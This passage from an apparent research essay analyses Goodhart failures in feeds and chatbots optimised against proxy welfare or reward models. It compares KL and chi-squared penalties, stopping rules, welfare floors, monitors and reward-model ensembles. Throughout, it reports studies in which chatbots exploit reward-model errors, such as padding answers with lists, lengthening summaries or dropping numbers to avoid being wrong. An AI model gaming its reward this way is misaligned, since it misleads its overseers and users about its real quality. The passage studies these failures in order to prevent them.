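| Those scoring above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| Those scoring above 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.002 | 10,000 |

The same gain in score requires a smaller KL divergence when it comes from replies with more extreme scores. If those extreme scores are all errors, people gain nothing. If scores were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.002 would allow a rise of only 0.06 standard deviations.

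Kwa and colleagues looked for such replies by searching for text that one open reward model scored very highly. Using the best text they found in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. That is a large divergence for a small gain, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce another error. A stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses. Similarly, a welfare model with a capped score might score a crisis no lower than a bad evening.

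A KL penalty can also discourage correcting the baseline's faults. Suppose the starting chatbot flatters people in half its replies. Training it never to flatter, while keeping the relative probabilities of its other replies unchanged, gives a KL divergence of 0.69. That is about 400 times the divergence of the exploit in the last row of the table, so the penalty strongly discourages this useful correction while barely discouraging the exploit.

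*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) proposes a chi-squared penalty instead. This divergence compares how often the new system and the baseline choose each option. It takes the ratio of the two frequencies, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages over the baseline. Because of the squaring, very large ratios increase the penalty sharply. Removing the flattery gives a divergence of 1, while the last exploit in the table gives 10,000.

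Kwa and colleagues describe an early version of this work, which found that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in the situations a system brings about. For a feed, this might mean comparing how often people are still watching at 3 a.m., as well as how often each clip appears. Kwa and colleagues note that this does not fix KL's weakness with heavy tails, which is a reason to change the measure of divergence too.

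The chi-squared measure also gives a guarantee for a proxy that is correlated with true utility across the baseline. Let r be the correlation, χ² the divergence and g the rise in the proxy, in baseline standard deviations. True utility is certain to rise if

g > √((1 − r²)χ²).

The right-hand side is the most the proxy can rise through errors alone. The part of the proxy unrelated to true utility has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and choosing options in different proportions can shift its average by at most √χ² times that. Any larger rise must come partly from true utility.

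This test is hard to pass. With normally distributed scores, a quantiliser at q = 0.1 raises the proxy by about 1.75 standard deviations and has a χ² of 9, so it passes only if r is above about 0.81. Cunningham and colleagues describe survey predictions with a typical correlation of 0.2, far below this threshold. A model that weak may still do good, but the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee also depends on the correlation with welfare itself, which may be lower than the correlation with survey answers.

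### When to stop

A company can also keep the objective unchanged and stop training before true utility falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule from a geometric account of how Goodhart failures occur. They represent a system's behaviour as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward corresponds to a direction in that space.

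Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise at first. Each time the point reaches a new face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose true utility is x + y, where x is viewing and y is sleep, but the feed's objective is x + 0.2y, which gives sleep too little weight. While people have time to spare, each step adds 1 to viewing and 0.2 to sleep. Once the day is full, each step adds 1 to viewing but removes 2 from sleep. The objective still rises by 0.6 a step, but true utility falls by 1.

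Karwowski and colleagues would stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below a threshold. The threshold is sin θ times the steepest possible gain, where θ is the largest angle the developers think could separate the proxy from the true reward. In the example the angle is 34 degrees, so the threshold is 55% of the steepest gain. When the day is full, the gain drops to 26%, so the rule stops the feed at the right moment. A company that wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would set the threshold at 17% and carry on.

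The researchers tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching paths, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With a correct limit on the angle, the rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

The loss is large because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle would start to fall, even though most of the others would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues therefore consider the rule most suitable where avoiding a Goodhart failure is essential. If the limit on the angle is wrong, the result can be as bad as having no rule.

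They suggest estimating the angle from costly but trusted evaluations. For a welfare model, this means a separate study of how people are doing. A correct limit ensures that people end up no worse off than at the start of training, but if the feed already makes them lose sleep at that point, they could remain just as badly off.

### Floors and monitors

The welfare model can also set a minimum standard. Suppose the feed whose model rewards a worthless cue with weight β = 2 has a model that covers well-being but not diversity. The feed maximises revenue and engagement quality while keeping well-being plus twice the cue at 5 or more. It uses the least of its budget by meeting this standard with a true well-being of 1 and a cue of 2, which together take 5 of the 100 units. Meeting it through well-being alone would require a true well-being of 5, which takes 25 units.

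| Use of the welfare model | Revenue plus quality | Well-being | Cue | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Floor of 5 | 13.8 | 1 | 2 | 14.8 |
| Floor of 15 | 10.5 | 3 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Added to the objective | 7.6 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 11.3 |

The feed exploits the cue whenever the company uses the model. With a floor, the pressure to exploit it ends once the feed reaches the floor. A low floor therefore still does a little good, while adding the same model to the objective does a lot of harm. A higher floor restores the pressure, and with a floor of 15 the company would have done better without the model.

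If the model ignored the cue, a floor of 5 would raise true utility to 17.2, close to the 17.3 from adding well-being to the objective. Using a floor can therefore sacrifice little true utility when the model is accurate, provided the company picks a sensible level.

A floor's level often comes from a baseline, even though the floor doesn't measure distance from it. A company that sets the minimum at its current feed's average score accepts that feed's effect on people as good enough. A floor can also permit a decline. If well-being starts at 6, the feed can use the cue to meet a floor of 5 while well-being falls to 1.

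The algorithm does not optimise a monitor's reading if the monitor is outside its objective, but staff do if they use that reading to choose what to launch. A team that tests 20 versions of the feed each week and always launches the one with the highest reading searches more than 1,000 versions a year.

The company could use the monitor's reading only to block harmful launches, which would set a welfare floor for each version of the feed as a whole. Repeated attempts can defeat this floor too. If a harmful version has a 5% chance of passing by mistake on each attempt, and the mistakes are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The company could reduce this risk by limiting resubmissions, hiding the model's details from the team that tunes the feed, or choosing some survey questions only after a launch.

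A monitor also needs a fixed baseline. If staff compare each version only with the previous one, they could miss a decline of 0.01 standard deviations per launch, because detecting it would take about 157,000 people in each group. Fifty such launches would lower well-being by half a standard deviation. Keeping a random group of users on an old version for a year or more would let staff detect the total decline.

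### Protecting what the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for an incomplete objective. The first is to forbid the robot to change any attribute the proxy leaves out. If the proxy correctly measures the value of the other attributes, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In their example of a feed with four attributes, revenue and quality start at 2, and diversity and well-being start at 6. If the company held diversity and well-being at 6, it could raise revenue and quality to 3.7 each, which would lift true utility from 16 to 19.5, close to the maximum of 20.

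But a company cannot easily hold well-being fixed without measuring it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the attributes to protect are presumably numerous and unknown. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by limiting a system's total effect on the world, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

In the second remedy, a person keeps revising the proxy as the robot works and can switch the robot off. This guarantees no improvement if the robot may destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, because the only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers attributes the proxy omits only to free resources for those it includes. If the person always targets the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, and the robot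 moves slowly enough between revisions, true utility rises.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each revision, the proxy includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest yield, and the robot holds the rest fixed. From (2, 2, 6, 6), the first revision could trade well-being for revenue until both equal 5.5, which raises true utility to 19.0. The next could trade diversity for quality, which raises true utility to 19.9. Two more revisions bring all four attributes to 5 and true utility to 20.

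Neth objects that this assumes most of the abilities and knowledge the company lacks. The company must be able to measure every attribute, since any of them may need to enter the proxy at some point, and it must know how much each contributes to true utility. A company with that knowledge would hardly need a proxy. Neth also objects to the result's reliance on compactness, but accepts that revising a proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

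Neth suggests a less demanding approach, "chill optimization". The company builds the best proxy it can, optimises it, stops if things get worse and then tries to build a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, and it keeps the company from continuing after it notices a decline. However, it may not reach the best state, and it may not help at all, since true utility could fall from the first step.

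Noticing one is difficult, as Neth concedes. Some of the things that matter may be impossible to measure, and harm can appear long after its cause. If a company changes its feed every week and needs eight weeks to learn how people are doing, it will have made eight more changes by the time it learns the effect of the first. People may also be worse off for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. A randomly chosen comparison group helps separate those reasons from the effects of the feed, though it would miss harm that reaches both groups through publishers.

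In the feed example, true utility falls slowly just after its peak, so the start of the decline is hard to detect, but stopping a little late loses little utility. A company that waits for an unmistakable fall may lose much more. Neth mentions that an organisation might also keep optimising for legal or institutional reasons after it knows the proxy has failed. Facebook's reluctance to weaken its "meaningful social interactions" metric suggests that commercial reasons can have the same effect.

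### An experiment in which caution seemed to backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more caution at one stage of training led to more exploitation at the next. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 chatbot on pairs of better and worse replies, each with a different strength of pressure to stay close to the original. They then trained each version further to raise its average score from three small reward models, and measured true performance by accuracy on school mathematics problems.

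They measure damage by comparing the reward with accuracy, each relative to its starting value, and adding up the periods when the reward was ahead. The total was 31.1 at the lowest level of caution, 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest. The researchers recommend moderate rather than maximum caution.

The evidence for this is weak. Three results would fall in ascending order by chance one time in six. Relative to their starting values, reward was usually behind accuracy, so the gap between them was mostly negative, and the damage measure excludes those periods. The gap reached about −3 million in the least cautious run, so dividing by a starting value near zero may have distorted the results. The level of caution in the first stage also set the strength of the penalty in the second, so the experiment varied both at once.

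Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that caution makes a chatbot's output less varied and easier to push towards the reward models' errors. But their measure of variety was almost identical in all three versions before the second stage, and their mathematical proof implies that caution should increase variety. The experiment does not establish that caution backfires. However, its second stage measured distance from the chatbot that the first stage had produced, which also matters for welfare models.

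### Choosing a baseline that is good for people

Updating the baseline after each round of training weakens the guarantees. If a company runs a quantiliser with q = 0.1 and adopts the resulting feed as its new baseline each time, the limit on harm rises to 10 times the original level after one round, 100 times after two and 1,000 times after three. Keeping the original baseline avoids this, but that baseline will become outdated as new clips and topics appear.

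The baseline itself may be bad. Suppose years of engagement ranking have taken the four-attribute feed to (7, 7, 1, 1), which uses the whole budget and is worth 16. If the company holds diversity and well-being fixed, no change to revenue and quality can raise the total. The best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), is worth 20, but a strong penalty on distance from the baseline would discourage that move.

The same applies to quantilisers. If 1% of the clips in an engagement-trained feed do serious harm that the welfare model misses, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 may show such clips up to 10% of the time. If they make up only 0.01% of a more carefully chosen base, it will show them at most 0.1% of the time. Changing the base can reduce the risk far more than a moderate change in q.

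One candidate for the base is a chronological feed of posts from accounts people follow. Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study preferred the chronological selection for political tweets, though not for tweets overall. For a chatbot, the base could be replies from experienced advisers. Either choice would probably reduce how much people use the company's product, and neither is certain to be good for them.

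A baseline is easier to test than a welfare model under strong optimisation, because it is a single system that does not search for the model's errors. A randomised trial on the scale of the Facebook deactivation studies could compare the baseline with the current feed. Serious harm to a few people might still not show up in the trial's average result, and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could make that harm ten times as common.

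## Penalising the welfare model's uncertainty

Keeping the feed close to a baseline penalises every unfamiliar clip, including those the welfare model judges correctly. An uncertainty penalty instead lowers a clip's predicted welfare according to how unreliable the prediction looks, so the feed can still move far from its current behaviour where the model's predictions seem reliable.

The usual way to estimate reliability is to train several models, called an ensemble. They may train on the same data from different random starting values, or on random resamples of one dataset, as Sahoo and colleagues' three reward models did. If the models disagree about a clip, at least one must be wrong, so the company lowers the clip's score.

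### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for chatbots. If k models give an output the scores R₁ to Rₖ, the combined score is:

- **Mean:** (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k
- **Worst case:** the lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose five models score a clip 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 7 and the worst case is 5. The variance is 2, so the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 7 − 0.5 × 2 = 6. Some researchers instead subtract the full standard deviation from the mean, which gives about 5.6.

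The mean offers little protection against a single bad model. If one model gives a poor clip 30 and the other four give it 5, the mean is 10, and the clip outranks one that all five rate 9. Under the worst-case rule the poor clip scores 5, because one sound model is enough to keep its score low. But under the same rule, one model that underrates a good clip can keep it out of the feed.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat the models' scores as a probability distribution p over the output's true value. An imaginary opponent may replace p with any other distribution Q to make the expected value as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The opponent's best choice multiplies the probability of each score r by e^(−r/β), which shifts weight towards the low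 scores. The output's effective score is then

−β ln(average of e^(−r/β)).

When β is very large, the opponent can hardly afford to change anything, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free, and the result is the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expression equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). For the clip with scores from 5 to 9, the values are:

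| β | Effective score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | −3 |
| Approaching 0 | 5 | Falls without limit |

With β = 0.1, the variance formula gives −3, although no model scored the clip below 5. Hahami and colleagues note that this is too cautious, but they still recommend the formula as a default for small ensembles, because these give poor estimates of the distribution's other features.

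Even the variance is hard to estimate. Hahami and colleagues put the estimate's typical relative error at 71% with five models, and by the same formula, reducing it to 10% would take about 200 models. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors, their measured variance will by chance be less than a tenth of the true variance on about 175 of every 10,000 clips a feed searches, and the penalty would barely affect those clips.

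The same mathematics can reward uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues start from a different assumption about how to act on an uncertain reward and obtain the formula with its signs reversed, which would raise the example clip's score from 7 to 7.8 when β = 1. The deduction therefore needs a justification beyond uncertainty itself, which is that an optimiser tends to pick options whose scores are too high.

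### What ensembles have achieved

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a gold scorer in place of people, a method they took from Gao and colleagues. Their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In half of the experiments, they reversed a quarter of the training labels, because people comparing replies disagree at about that rate. They trained the five models in each ensemble on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples.

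When the chatbot picked the best of up to 12,500 replies, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The score did not decline at any search size under the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did under the mean rule when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules delayed the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced performance considerably.

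Apart from the random reversals, these labels were correct by design. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human judgements and reported more mixed results. For each model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained language models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 replies, their picks differed more than half the time.

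That disagreement made ensembles useful. In one summarising task, summaries picked by the largest single reward models beat the original system's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% for an ensemble of separately pretrained models. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

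But Eisenstein and colleagues found five faults that ensembles did not prevent. In one task, about 8% of the training replies contained lists, but about half of the chatbot's answers did after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every model in the ensemble gave higher scores to answers with these faults, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

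Ensembles tend to be good at flagging cases near the boundary between better and worse replies. But strong optimisation pushes a chatbot's replies far from the training data, where all the models in the ensemble may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

More recent tests also suggest that having several models matters more than the rule for combining their scores. Afrin and Shihab's *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions. Taking the mean score selected a correct answer to 12 questions, adding an uncertainty penalty selected one to 13, and using the best single model selected one to 9. The small chatbot that wrote the answers was rarely right, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the rules. In Fu and Xue's *UMM-RM* (2026), a single model judged 44.6% of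 pairs correctly on a helpfulness test, while ensembles of four models judged about 55% correctly under each of the three rules.

### Penalising what is unfamiliar

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and run a reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead estimates uncertainty with one reward model and a small helper network. The helper learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its error grows on answers unlike those it was trained on, so the error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The final score is the reward minus a multiple of that error.

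They tested the method by having a three-billion-parameter chatbot write up to 512 answers to each question. The helper was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard mostly tests other kinds of reasoning.

| Percentage of correct answers, peak → at 512 candidates | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
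| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone (most familiar answer) | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder sets, though, the company would have done best to ignore the reward model and choose the most familiar answer. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model gave high scores to long, elaborate answers whether or not they were right, while familiar answers tended to follow the required format. Typical answers to school problems are often correct, but a typical evening on a feed may leave the viewer short an hour of sleep, and penalising unfamiliarity would then favour more evenings like it.

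The helper also must not reproduce the representations too accurately. A larger helper reproduced them more accurately but gave worse final results, because it also reproduced strange answers well.

Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, their method beats ordinary best-of-n selection by a margin that grows with the number of candidates. The proof assumes that answers follow a normal distribution and that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of its features. It also assumes that the reward model is exactly right about familiar features and wrong only about unfamiliar ones. A welfare model trained on surveys that miss lost sleep violates the last assumption, because it is wrong even about ordinary clips.

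Miao and colleagues penalise unfamiliarity similarly, measuring it as a reply's distance from the starting chatbot's replies in the reward model's internal representation. They prove that their penalty is equivalent to pessimistic scoring within that representation.

### When errors come from thin data

A penalty works best when the welfare model is wrong mainly because it has seen too few examples. Suppose viewers' ratings of any one type of clip have a standard deviation of 2. Cooking videos have 5,000 ratings that average 6.5, with a standard error of about 0.03. A new type of clip has four ratings that average 7.2, with a standard error of 1. A feed that ranks by average alone puts the new type first. Subtracting one standard error leaves cooking at about 6.5 and lowers the new type to 6.2, so cooking ranks first until there is better evidence for the new type.

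Models trained on such data will probably disagree about the new type, because their random starting values matter more when the data constrain the predictions less. This may be why ensembles helped most in Coste and colleagues' experiments when the labels were noisy. The penalty also shrinks as ratings come in, unlike a penalty on distance from a fixed baseline.

A fixed penalty can still be too small for a large search. The more new types the company searches, the more standard errors it has to subtract, though the number grows slowly. Suppose there are 100 new types with four ratings each, all truly worth 6. The one with the luckiest ratings will average about 8.5, and subtracting one standard error leaves it at 7.5, well above cooking. The company would need to subtract just over two standard errors to keep it below cooking, and about three and a half if there were 10,000 new types.

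Penalising uncertainty also disadvantages people about whom the company knows little. If few speakers of a small language answer surveys, the models' predictions for clips in that language will be uncertain, and the feed will show fewer of those clips. As with retraining, the company then gathers too little data to correct the models, unless the feed keeps showing a small random share of clips with uncertain predictions.

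The penalty's effect also depends on whose disagreement the company penalises. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts scores both when models disagree and when human raters do. More data reduces disagreement between models but may not reduce disagreement between raters. A film about grief might comfort half its viewers and upset the other half, however many of them the company asks. The company would do better to learn which viewers the film helps, because penalising their disagreement would push the feed towards clips that nobody minds.

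### Errors that every model shares

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the error in their mean score as

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If each model has a variance of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.6, the average of five models has a variance of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. As the number of models, J, grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches 0.6, so adding models cannot bring the variance below 0.6.

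| Number of models | Variance of the mean's error, independent errors | Variance of the mean's error, correlation 0.6 | Average variance between models, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In each row, the last two columns add up to 1 because any error that doesn't show up as disagreement between the models remains in their mean. Five models with independent errors would disagree far more, with a variance of 0.8 between them, but their mean would be much more accurate. For a given level of individual error, closer agreement therefore means a less accurate mean, yet it lowers the uncertainty penalty.

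The shared error also limits what a search can gain. Suppose true welfare has a variance of 1 across clips, and welfare and the errors are normal and independent of each other. The top-scoring clip out of 1,000 then has an average true welfare of 2.3 with one model and 2.5 with five. Unlimited models would raise that only to 2.6, while five models with independent errors would reach 3.0.

A correlation of this size is plausible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models used as judges, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. The nine came from seven model families, so using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

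*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a related result for chatbots trained on the mean score of an ensemble. As the ensemble grows, the outcome approaches that of training on the true values, but only if the models' errors average out to zero. Otherwise it approaches that of training on the true values plus the shared bias. With a KL penalty of strength 1, if every model overrates an output by 2 points, its frequency relative to accurately rated outputs is about 7 times what it should be. Halving the penalty raises the figure to about 55. Adding more models with the same bias doesn't change either figure.

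A company also cannot find the shared error by analysing the scores more closely. Suppose all five models give a clip 8. The clip may be worth 8, or it may be worth 4 and all five models overrate it by 4. The scores are identical either way, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. If each clip's true welfare rises by some amount, which can differ between clips, and every model's error on that clip falls by the same amount, the scores do not change. The company needs either information from outside the ensemble or extra assumptions about how the errors arise to separate true welfare from shared error.

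A penalty can make matters worse. Suppose the feed has to choose between two clips:

| | Models' scores | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip X | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Clip Y | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 5.6 | 7 |

The wrong clip, X, already has a mean score 1 point higher than Y's, and the penalty widens the gap to 2.4. If all five models had given X a score of 6.5, Y would have had the higher mean, but the penalty would have put X ahead. The penalty leaves the feed little to gain from clips that only one model overrates, so the feed gains more from clips that all of them overrate. In that case, the penalty has moved the Goodhart failure to errors that are harder to detect.

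### Welfare models that learn from the same reports

The most worrying errors about welfare are likely to be shared across models. If five models learn from the same ratings, all five will miss whatever viewers do not notice or report. Five models trained on the ratings from Cheng and colleagues' experiments would all judge the agreeable chatbot's replies to be good, though those replies left people less willing to apologise. Pretraining the models separately would not help, because the fault is in the ratings.

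Training the models on different labels might expose real conflicts between measures of welfare. One model could predict ratings given straight after a clip, another how people feel the next morning, and a third whether they regret the evening a week later. A clip that numbs a bad mood might then score 8, 5 and 4. But all three models still rely on what people say about themselves, so they would all miss any effect that people never connect with the feed. They would also disagree about many harmless clips simply because they measure different things.

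### Checks from outside the ensemble

Afrin and Shihab use "anchor" to mean a separate measure of quality to compare the ensemble against. For a welfare model, the anchor might be a delayed outcome, such as whether someone is still seeing their friends three months later, or a different kind of measure, such as sleep recorded by a wristband. An anchor can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, as long as its errors have different causes from the models' errors.

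A single noisy anchor can make an ensemble look worse than it is. Take the five models whose mean has an error variance of 0.68, and compare them with an anchor whose own error has a variance of 0.5. The gap between the two has a variance of 1.18, and the company cannot tell how much of it to blame on the models. With two anchors, it can subtract each from the mean score and multiply the two gaps for every clip. If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors, the anchor noise cancels out on average and the products average 0.68. (This assumes that all the errors average zero.)

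An anchor that shares the models' error has the opposite effect. The error common to all five models contributes a variance of 0.6 to the 0.68. If a follow-up survey contains the same error, subtracting the survey result cancels that part and leaves a gap of only 0.08, so the company would conclude that its models were nearly perfect. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a milder version of this. They measured less exploitation with an evaluator trained on the same human judgements as the reward models than with a general language model that had not learned from those judgements.

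Good anchors are scarce where nobody can check the answer. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, two anchors from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, which are closer to questions about welfare. A wristband measures sleep, so its error as a measure of welfare includes everything else that affects it, and some of that may be related to what the models get wrong.

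Useful precision also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to guarantee a limit on the ensemble's error with 80 pairs of answers, but the margin for uncertainty was about 36 times the typical estimate. They calculate that they would have needed around 100,000. Slow anchors, which a company cannot match to single clips, are more practical for comparing whole versions of a feed in randomly chosen groups.

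If the company paid for outside measurement of only the clips on which the models disagree, it would save money but miss the errors that the models share. A random sample of the clips that the feed selects would include those errors.

The anchor stays independent only while nobody optimises it. Suppose a company estimates sleep from the hours when a phone lies still. At first, the measure's errors have little to do with which clips the feed shows. If the company then adds still hours to the objective, the feed can score well by showing clips that lead people to put down the phone and watch television, which the measure will count as sleep. Afrin and Shihab extend their guarantees to a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors stay equally well behaved at each step, and they warn that this condition can fail when training keeps changing the system.

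Using the anchor to choose between versions of the feed also weakens it. Suppose a company compares 20 versions that are equally good, and each reading has a typical error of 0.02 standard deviations. The highest reading will overstate that version's benefit by about 0.037 on average, which is more than half the improvement that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook for six weeks. Measuring the chosen version again with new respondents would remove this error, because it is due to chance. New respondents would not correct the still-phone measure, since their phones also lie still while they watch television. To correct that measure, the company would need another one that it had not used to train or choose the feed.
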